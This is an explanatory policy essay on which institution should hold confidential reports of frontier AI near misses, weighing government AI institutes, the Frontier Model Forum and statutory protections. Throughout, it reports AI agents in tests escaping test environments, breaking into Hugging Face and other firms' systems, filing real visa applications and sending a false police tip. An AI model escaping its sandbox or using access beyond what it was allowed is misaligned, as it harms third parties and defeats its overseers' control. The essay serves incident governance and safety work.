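# Who should hold confidential reports of AI near misses: the candidate institutions and their independence

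## What a steward of confidential AI incident reports does

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, see failures and near misses that outsiders and rival developers do not. Under many proposals, they would report these events in confidence to a steward, much as American pilots report close calls to a system that NASA runs. The steward would protect the reports, analyse them, decide what to release and pass on the lessons. Frontier AI has no agreed steward yet. The candidates include a government AI institute, an association of the developers themselves, a new charity and an insurer, and their supporters disagree mostly about how independent the steward should be and from whom.

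Events in the summer of 2026 gave that argument some urgency. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that takes actions on computers by itself) had broken into some of its systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that the intrusion had come from one of its own cybersecurity tests. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) traces these events. On 26 August OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR, an outside evaluator, published its study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

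*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could go on. About a month before that, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

Other developers then found cases of their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 records of past tests and on 30 July described three cases in which Claude had got into real companies' systems. The search missed some records, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Meta also reported a case. Google confirmed three on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story.

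None of this came out through a reporting system. The companies chose when to speak and whom to tell, and did not always choose well. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Existing law did little to change this. No US federal law clearly requires such reports, and California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry, as GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes.

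A steward of confidential AI incident reports mainly supports information sharing, which slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments aimed at prevention. The slides distinguish this from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated government body. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems built both to learn from events and to hold companies to account are rare, because the two aims call for conflicting designs. People volunteer less information to an office that can fine them. Who should do the learning for AI is still undecided. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management*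 (2026) still listed incident information sharing and the division of responsibilities as future work.

### Incidents and near misses

The most useful definitions come from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for developers issued in October 2026 by three US agencies, namely the standards agency NIST (through its AI centre, CAISSI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices* defines a control incident as an event in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has imposed, whether to define the task or to maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes an agent that misbehaves because someone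 planted malicious instructions in a web page.

A control incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks through a limit set for it. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

An incident need not cause harm. When OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in the spring, the event could count as an incident even if nobody outside the company suffered, provided the breach was significant. A near miss comes before that point, when a security gap exists but no agent has used it.

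Much of the law covers only incidents that have already caused harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the competing definitions and finds that the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's "critical safety incident" is also mostly about harm, with an exception for a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The paper also finds that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. GovAI proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses. Until legislators do that, a confidential channel can add most by collecting them, because a near miss has no victim to raise the alarm, as Hugging Face could when someone broke in.

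### One near miss, from report to archive

In an invented example, a frontier developer called Alder rents a test environment from an outside vendor and tells its unreleased model that the environment is a sealed simulation. Nine days in, an engineer notices that the environment has had a live internet connection all along. The records show that no agent used it. The engineer closes the connection, and Alder sends a report to a steward.

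At intake the steward reads the names of Alder, the engineer, the vendor and the model, along with the dates. Anyone could learn from one page that an unreleased model exists, roughly how capable Alder believes it is (the difficulty of the test is a clue) and where Alder's defences were weak. A rival would pay for that page, and an investor might too.

An analyst then goes back to the engineer to ask whether anyone had tested the connection beforehand, whether the vendor knew about it, and whether the same thing had happened before. These conversations can reveal what a company's written account leaves out, but they are also where a steward could do a reporter the most damage. The engineer might mention that a colleague raised the problem on the second day and a manager let the test continue. An analyst could learn from that who should have the authority to stop a test, but a prosecutor could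 use it as evidence. Wei and Heim distinguish open, confidential and anonymous reporting by who has access to the reporter's identity. Anonymity would protect the engineer better, but the analyst could not ask follow-up questions.

The analyst then de-identifies the report by removing whatever would reveal which company or person it came from, starting with names and exact dates. Whether to remove the vendor's name is harder to decide, because it helps identify Alder but is also the most useful fact in the report. The steward will probably keep a key linking the stripped version to its source, at least while questions remain, and anyone who gets hold of the key can reverse the de-identification.

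The steward then adds the stripped report to those from other developers and can look for patterns that no single firm could see. Suppose that another developer reported a similar connection a month ago, in an environment from the same vendor. Each firm saw only a slip in its own set-up, but the two reports together show a fault at the vendor.

A real case occurred in the summer of 2026. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces the breaches that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed from outside testing (a separate matter from Hugging Face) to one cause. All four had used the same testing company, Irregular, which confirmed that the breaches were part of the same issue. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding that left the test systems online while its models believed they were in a simulation. Constantin observes that a badly configured test environment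 is a problem of supplier management and calls for a different remedy from four developers losing control of their models, which is what the four announcements over seven weeks appeared to show.

A steward could have given only limited help in this example. Between the first discovery and the last, it could have prompted Irregular's other customers to search their own records. It could also have told developers that had never used Irregular what to look for in their own arrangements. But it could not have analysed the cases in the spring, because nobody had noticed them yet; Anthropic did not find its January case in its records until August. Irregular says that it told the developers concerned in late July, so they did not need a steward to learn of the fault after that.

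By this stage the steward also knows how the firms compare, which the firms themselves do not. A regulator could use the comparison to choose which firms to investigate, and an insurer could use it to set premiums. Both might draw the wrong conclusion, because a firm with many reports may be better at noticing its mistakes and more willing to admit them.

If the fault could recur next week, the steward has to alert others before the analysis is complete. Naming the vendor in the alert lets its customers act at once, but the vendor could then lose its business because of two reports, and every reader learns that the source is one of the vendor's customers. Someone also has to decide who hears first. A steward that warned its paying members a week before everyone else would in effect be selling safety information.

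The steward can publish lessons later and in less detail. For example, it might advise developers to verify that a test environment has no outside connection before they run an agent in it. The steward learns nothing new at this stage, but it controls the wording. It could soften a lesson that embarrasses a funder or omit the detail that makes it useful, and readers who cannot see the original reports could not tell.

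Finally, the steward must decide whether to keep the original report. Old records have value that nobody can foresee when filing them, as Anthropic's belated discovery shows, but officials with legal powers may also seek them. Sabin reported that within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, the Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents. A steward that held Alder's original report would be an obvious target for similar demands. Destroying the report would leave the steward with nothing to hand over, but also with no way to answer a later charge that it had buried something serious.

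### Six firms and a missing name

Aviation is the usual model for confidential incident reporting, but de-identification works far better there than in AI because there are so many possible reporters. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes at the US Federal Aviation Administration for industry workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians. Once the names are removed, a pilot's report of a confusing runway sign could have come from any of thousands of people.

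There are about half a dozen frontier AI firms. Fischer and Presta name six companies that signed a White House accord on controls and audits in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia. The exact list is debatable, but the number is about right. Someone who receives a de-identified report from this group therefore has roughly a one-in-six chance of guessing the source before reading it.

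Every technical detail then improves the reader's chance of guessing which firm sent the report. If the details fit only *m* firms, and each is equally likely to have sent it, that chance is 1/*m*. In the Alder example, if four of the six developers rent test environments from outside vendors, mentioning a vendor raises the chance from one in six to one in four. If only two of those four were testing an unreleased model that month, mentioning the month and the model's status raises it to one in two. A reader who works at the other of those two firms, and knows that the report is not its own, knows who sent it.

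If there were 100,000 possible reporters, five details that each ruled out half of those remaining would still leave more than 3,000 people. With six firms, three such details are enough to narrow the list to one.

Assuming that all the firms are equally likely to be the source also overstates their anonymity. If one developer reports more often than the rest, readers will guess that developer first, so the most candid firm will draw the most suspicion. Readers can also identify a source later, because a company that publicly discloses an incident gives them dates and circumstances to compare with old notices.

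Opening the channel to more people does not solve this. Employees, testing vendors and cloud providers all see things that a developer's management may miss, and Wei and Heim make a good case for hearing from many kinds of reporter, but the reports would still be about the same six firms. An employee who reports without the employer's knowledge is even easier to identify, since the team that ran a given test may have a dozen members and the employer knows all of them.

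To make the source of a report harder to identify, the steward can delay publication, combine several reports into one notice or remove more detail. Each of these makes the notice less useful, and the detail that identifies a firm is often what another firm needs to fix the same fault. De-identification is also weakest against rivals, who know the field best and have the most to gain from a correct guess. It is still worth doing, but a developer deciding whether to report should assume that some readers will work out the source. The developer's protection then depends on who the steward is and what rules bind the people who receive its notices.

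### Five tests of a steward

Two of the tests for comparing the candidates concern trust. Firms have to believe that their reports will not reach competitors in a usable form through a board member, a seconded employee or a careless alert. The public has to believe that the lessons are honest and that companies cannot use the steward to bury embarrassing events. An arrangement that reassures one group can alarm the other. For example, a board made up of the developers' own security chiefs might reassure only the firms.

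The third test is funding, which covers who pays, for how long, and what happens if a payer dislikes a finding. The fourth is exposure to capture. A captured body serves those it depends on rather than its stated purpose, and a steward depends on people for reports, expertise and access as well as money. The last test is distance from enforcement, meaning how separate the steward is in law, staff and data access from anyone who can punish the reporter.

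A founding document can give a steward formal independence. A statute can forbid it to pass reports to a regulator, fixed terms can protect its director from dismissal, and a budget set several years ahead can protect it from annual funding disputes. Independence in practice depends on what the staff feel free to do in their daily work, and a steward can have either kind of independence without the other.

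A steward with an excellent statute can still depend on developers if reporting is voluntary. If one of six developers stops sending reports, the steward may lose a sixth of its material, or far more if that developer was the candid one. Its director knows this when deciding how bluntly to word a notice, so developers can influence the wording without making a threat. The steward's analysts also come from a small profession in which the developers are the largest employers, and some of them will want to go back. A charity with no statutory protection could be more independent than this steward if it had many funders and had shown that it would publish a finding one of them disliked.

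Irregular's position in the summer of 2026 roughly illustrates how a separate company can differ from a steward. By late July it knew of a fault that ran across several frontier developers, which is close to what a steward would know. It told the developers concerned and, by its own account, fixed the problem. It publicly confirmed that all four developers' cases were one issue only in September, after the Google story broke. It is not improper for a contractor to deal with its clients first, but being a separate company did not make Irregular a source of lessons for everyone else.

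## The case for a government AI institute

Irregular had clients to consider when it decided whom to tell. A government AI institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises officials on their risks, doesn't sell to developers or compete with them. It could warn every developer at once, including firms that would never join an industry association, and it would have no paying members to warn first.

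The existing institutes also have some of the people and contacts that a steward would need. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US institute test their major models before and after release. NIST's mission statement for that institute's successor, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), describes it as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research. In the Alder example, staff who had tested Alder's model a month earlier would have a fair idea of what it could have done with a live internet connection, while a charity's analyst would probably have to rely on Alder's account.

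Security clearances matter because a near miss can involve state secrets as well as company secrets. If an AI agent finds an unreported flaw in the software that runs power stations but does not exploit it, somebody should ask whether a foreign intelligence service already knows about it. Few people outside government could get an answer. CAISI's mission includes working with the Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies, although the evaluations it leads under its agreements with developers are unclassified.

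*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further and proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, a set of claims about why the system is safe to release. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and demand the information it needed to find the cause.

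Unlike most current laws, this definition would cover near misses. If Alder had claimed that its test environments were sealed, the open connection would count whether or not an agent had used it. But an agency that can compel evidence is better suited to handling emergencies than to learning from mistakes. Alder's engineer might tell a steward about the manager who let the test continue, but would want a lawyer before telling this agency.

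### A reporting hub at NIST

In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, asked Congress to set up a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Robusto's memo for the group, *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, proposed that the hub accept reports from developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI systems. The forms would have room for a lot of information but require very little. People filing reports could give their names to the hub's staff and stay anonymous to everyone else. The hub would also collect reports of "hazards", situations that could plausibly lead to an incident, which would include near misses.

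Robusto proposed putting the hub at NIST because the agency has AI expertise, already runs a national database of software flaws, and is "a non-regulatory agency with excellent industry relationships". Nearly 300 organisations had joined its AI safety consortium by then. NIST's researchers could also sort the reports into types and turn what they learned into standards and guidance. Robusto wanted legislation to make the hub last and let it guarantee confidentiality. Existing databases without such guarantees, Robusto observed, mostly collect incidents that have already attracted media attention.

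The memo cites two federal systems as models, and the first fits much better. In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA, which has no power over pilots, takes their reports, and the regulator funds the system. That is good evidence that a government body can be a steward. The National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, is a public catalogue of software flaws. It shows that NIST can classify technical reports in large numbers, but it is little evidence that NIST can keep them confidential. NIST also fell far behind with the database in 2024, after it cut back its analysis of new entries.

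Developers might also worry about the hub's purpose and scope. Robusto wants the hub's data to "ground future regulatory and legislative interventions", so a firm could reasonably expect its candour to help produce new rules, even if nobody fined it for the event itself. The scope is very wide, with examples in the memo ranging from a tenant-screening algorithm accused of racial discrimination to the misuse of AI to develop biological weapons. Handling a tenant's complaint takes different skills from phoning Alder's engineer, and a small staff may not have both.

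NIST has not taken on this role. Its May 2026 workshop on incident management drew more than 400 participants, and in November it published their views as Internal Report 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST's summary does not name a body to receive and share reports, and it leaves information sharing to future work. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, set out two initial workstreams with the AI centre, one on responding to attacks on AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. Both would produce guidance for organisations that handle incidents themselves, without creating a steward.

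A federal channel for near misses exists on paper. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA includes "Notify Government" among its ten voluntary practices. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance creates channels for telling all three agencies about incidents and near misses. A developer that trusts NIST's scientists therefore also has to consider CISA and the NSA, an intelligence agency, as recipients.

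The agencies describe reportable events slightly differently. In its press release on the joint guidance, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance does not require any effect outside the developer. If an agent broke out of a test environment but stayed within the developer's network, that would be an incident under the guidance but arguably not under the press release.

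Government also has a patchy record of passing on what it learns. The law firm Wiley summarised a federal inspector general's review of cyber-threat sharing in *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works but Barriers Remain*. The review found that companies held back partly for fear of "regulatory consequences", and that federal bodies remained reluctant to share information with the private sector. Developers would have little reason to keep sending reports to a steward that shared few lessons from them.

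### Washington, London and Brussels

The three most plausible government stewards differ greatly in their legal positions. One of them, CAISI, is part of NIST, within the Commerce Department. It works with developers through voluntary agreements and cannot fine them. Its records are subject to the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, but officials have to invoke the exemption, and a requester can challenge it in court.

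CAISI's mission statement lists six groups of tasks, none of which includes receiving incident reports. One task is to represent US interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That could reassure American developers, but it would also give a European regulator a reason to doubt any CAISI notice that played down a fault at an American firm.

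Britain's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers launched it in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, renamed it the AI Safety Institute that November, and gave it its current name in February 2025. The institute has no statute of its own and no power to demand information from developers or punish them. Britain also has no dedicated frontier AI regulator to which the institute could pass a report.

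The British institute is probably the furthest of the three from enforcement, but only while British law stays as it is. Ministers can rewrite its remit without asking Parliament, and a new AI regulator might seek access to its files. Most frontier developers are American and would be sending details of unreleased models to a foreign ministry. This may trouble them less than expected, since NIST lists joint testing by the two countries' institutes, including tests of a model before its release.

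The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis. It is part of the European Commission, and the AI Act gives the Commission power to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. That duty keeps reports from outsiders, but it does not separate the officials who read reports from those who enforce the act, so if Alder reported a near miss, the same office could open a case against it.

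### Existing duties to report

Developers will have to send some reports to government whoever becomes the steward. The main laws name these recipients.

| Law | Recipient | Time limit | Who can seek or impose penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | State attorney general |
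| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | State attorney general |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | European Commission |

California comes closest to separating the body that receives reports from the one that enforces the law. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. But it may also pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, which weakens the separation. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, the Los Angeles Times reported. New York has put its office inside a department that already regulates banks and insurers.

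None of the three laws requires developers to report near misses in general. California officials placed even the Hugging Face break-in below their threshold, so Alder's unused connection would certainly fall below it too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators settle on stricter rules. They want California to make sure that government receives enough information on serious incidents, and to decide how officials should triage it. The later jobs of the report's contributors also show how small the pool of potential staff is. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

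Developers' voluntary promises covered little of this before the summer of 2026. Future of Life Institute (2025), which compared developers' commitments to notify governments, found no framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the second tier of its safety standard. That promise depends on what a model can do, so a near miss such as Alder's would not trigger it.

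At an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, with a focus on near misses. Interested countries would agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, then collect it and exchange it securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports Wong's argument that users of AI, including governments, also run into serious failures and near misses that existing rules may not require anyone to report. The pilot would test what works before countries considered a wider framework.

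Under this idea, a steward would depend less on what developers choose to send, because users would report too, and no single government could close the whole system. But each new country would add people who can read the reports, perhaps including a regulator. If the European Commission took part through the AI Office, for example, a near miss that a firm had described in confidence to the British institute could reach officials who can fine that firm. Wong's proposal also relies on the participating countries to collect reports, and many aren't set up to do so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) studied 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

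### CAISSI since 2023

The American centre is the obvious candidate, because most frontier developers are American and it already tests their models. It has changed a good deal since the Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised, as MeriTalk reported, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". By October 2026 it was CAISSI, in line with the Trump administration's preference for the term "super intelligence". The NIST consortium that Robusto had cited as a sign of industry's trust also dropped "safety" from its name and, according to The National (2026), made AI innovation and adoption its focus.

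The institute changed less in 2025 than its new name suggests. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, gave ARI's view that the institute's core mission was continuing, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would remain within the agency. The centre kept testing models, including several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai.

For a steward, though, custody is a problem, because reports can stay sensitive for years and the institution holding them can change in that time. A developer that had confided in a safety institute in 2024 would now, without having been consulted, have its file in a centre whose mission includes ensuring "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", though it might not mind.

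The centre has also lost much of its leadership. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that the centre's director had resigned after three months. OpenAI admitted the same day that its test was behind the Hugging Face break-in. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as the centre's acting head. In October, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre about six months earlier.

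By November the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The wire story called the centre "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, the centre helped write the October guidance, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. Still, a steward's main product is what it publishes, so a centre that cannot decide for itself when to publish would be a poor steward.

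The centre's size also matters. Congress provided up to $10 million for the original institute in fiscal 2024, far less than the £100 million Britain started with, and the possible workload has since grown. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that many researchers at frontier companies thought hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments might have happened over the summer. Even if the number was a few hundred, and each case needed only one conversation like the one with Alder's engineer, the calls alone could occupy a small team for months.

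### A channel designed at the Pentagon

In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He formerly chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, and later served as a federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Another of its four leaders is Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman in 2025 of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer-protection law. The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but its leaders know how to build a case against a company.

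The Force's first case began when Anthropic voluntarily told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The model was meant to fill in a practice copy of the form but had found the real one on a State Department website. The Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders then warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

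They had some reason to complain about delay. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. But other developers will also have noticed that the company had itself disclosed the case that drew the warning. The Force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of firms that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

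At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force assigned Emil Michael, a vice chair and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design the reporting process. The process should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Michael has since vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*).

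A threat like that may well produce more reports of serious incidents, which outsiders would probably discover anyway, but it is much less likely to produce reports of near misses. Nobody outside Alder knows about the open connection, so Alder risks little by keeping quiet and much more by reporting it to a body that can block its exports.

The Pentagon had already punished one developer, Anthropic, which had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of defence work. In August 2026 a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld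 the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the appeals ruling still stood.

That dispute did not involve incident reports, so it does not prove that the Pentagon would misuse them. But the court's reasoning still creates a problem for a reporting scheme. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A useful near-miss report describes that same ability, because it explains how the developer monitors a model and what it changed afterwards. Anthropic, and any other developer that expected a contract dispute with the Pentagon, would have to think hard before sending such a report to a channel that the Pentagon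 had designed.

### What a statute could fix

A supporter of a government steward can answer that these are the failings of one administration and of bodies that no law protects. The fate of the US Cyber Safety Review Board supports that answer. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021 to study major cyber incidents and publish the lessons. Its members were federal officials and security experts from industry. In 2024 it blamed a Chinese intrusion into US officials' email on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, a large government supplier. In January 2025, within a day or so of President Trump's inauguration, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members along with those of all its other advisory committees. The dismissals ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

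An executive order had created the board, so the next administration could end it without asking Congress. A statute could have made that much harder. For an AI steward, Congress could set the director's term, authorise money for several years, forbid officials outside the steward from seeing identifiable reports, and bar the White House from borrowing the steward's staff.

Fixed terms are the least certain of these protections. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Supreme Court struck down a law that protected the sole director of a federal agency from dismissal at the president's will. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Court declined to make the constitutionality of such protection depend on how much power an agency has, so a steward might lose it even if it had no power to punish anyone. Funding could also be at risk, because a law that authorises a budget does not supply the money. Congress usually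 votes the funds each year, so it could cut the budget of a steward that had embarrassed a well-connected developer without changing the steward's founding statute.

A statute could help most by protecting confidentiality. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, is a useful precedent. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In return, it exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, keeps them out of evidence in court, and generally bars governments from using information obtained only through a company's report to regulate or penalise it.

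For frontier AI, however, rules about how officials use a report would not be enough. An official who had read Alder's report could refuse it an export licence and give another reason, and Alder would struggle to prove the connection. Congress would also have to control who reads the reports. That would rule out the arrangement now taking shape, in which NIST, the NSA and CISA all receive them and a Pentagon official designs the process.

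The 2022 act also shows that such protection can take years. CISA missed the statutory deadline for the detailed rule, and in July 2026 it expected to finish in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). On 10 November, Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that the rule was still awaiting White House review. A voluntary hub for AI would need less rule-making than a mandate covering whole industries. But if Congress passed an AI law in early 2027 and the rule-making moved at the same pace, developers would still be waiting for the rule in autumn 2031.

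## The case for the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum could hold confidential near-miss reports without waiting for Congress to act. It is the developers' own association, and its members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. It has no power to fine them, the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to it, and its leadership does not change with the administration.

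Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members in his June testimony to a House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. This allows it to serve its members' common business interests, which a charity may not do, although it has a policy against lobbying. An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the director, and members' fees fund the work, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. To join, a company must publish guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, promise at least three years of financial support, and show that it can build or deploy such models at scale, according to the Forum's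 *Membership*.

### What the members share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. The threats category covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model, as well as clues about who is responsible. Capabilities of concern are abilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

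The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling this scope and the legal protections. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations and finding weaknesses in their own systems. A new steward would have to negotiate these terms again with the same companies.

In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had shared the information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Its staff had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* gives no number of reports and describes no case. An outsider can't tell whether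 all six companies contributed or one supplied nearly everything, or whether any warning arrived in time to be useful. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold names, but it doesn't explain the missing totals, since NASA publishes the number of reports its aviation system receives.

The most specific public account of the channel in use is Bloomberg's April 2026 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about "adversarial distillation". In adversarial distillation, a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. Meserole told the subcommittee that the copy acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, so there is a safety reason to prevent this.

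Rivals also have a commercial reason to discuss distillation. Each company loses when a competitor copies its model, and it can report the copying without admitting a mistake. But companies have a commercial reason not to report near misses. Alder would be telling five competitors that its test environment had been open to the internet for nine days, and would get no immediate benefit.

### Near misses and the limits of the agreement

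The Forum has nevertheless argued that near misses belong in a channel like its own. Its May 2026 issue brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in the same way as the slides for NIST's workshop that month. The Forum argues that formal reports to government should follow a defined event, and that many near misses and false alarms will fall below any sensible threshold. It adds that these may still matter for safety, and that voluntary channels are "generally better suited to surfacing and analyzing them".

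One argument is that a very broad legal definition could bring officials so many reports that they miss the serious ones. Another is that a legal deadline can force a company to explain an event before it has found the cause, whereas a voluntary exchange can wait for a proper analysis. The Forum also warns that companies would "rationally limit what they share" if taking part in an exchange could itself trigger a duty to report.

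This fits Wei and Heim's finding that systems for learning and systems for accountability need conflicting designs. The Forum's members would also benefit from narrower reporting laws, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger weakness is that the argument supports voluntary channels in general. NASA runs one for pilots, and a charity could run one for AI developers, so the Forum still has to show that an association of the reporters would do the job better than a government agency or a charity.

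As written, the agreement does not clearly cover a developer's own loss-of-control near misses. Alder's open connection was a fault in the test environment, while the vulnerabilities category concerns flaws in models. Nobody was attacking Alder, so there was no threat to report. The model did not use the connection, so the event revealed no new capability. "Model autonomy", one of the Forum's examples of a capability of concern, comes closest, but it refers to what a model can do, and Alder would be reporting its own failure to check something. A lawyer reading the agreement generously might find a category for the event, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise Alder not to send the report.

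The members could fix this by adding a fourth category. The Forum already lists loss of control among the risks that need better information channels. The permitted uses would let a recipient use Alder's report to improve its monitoring or check its own test environments.

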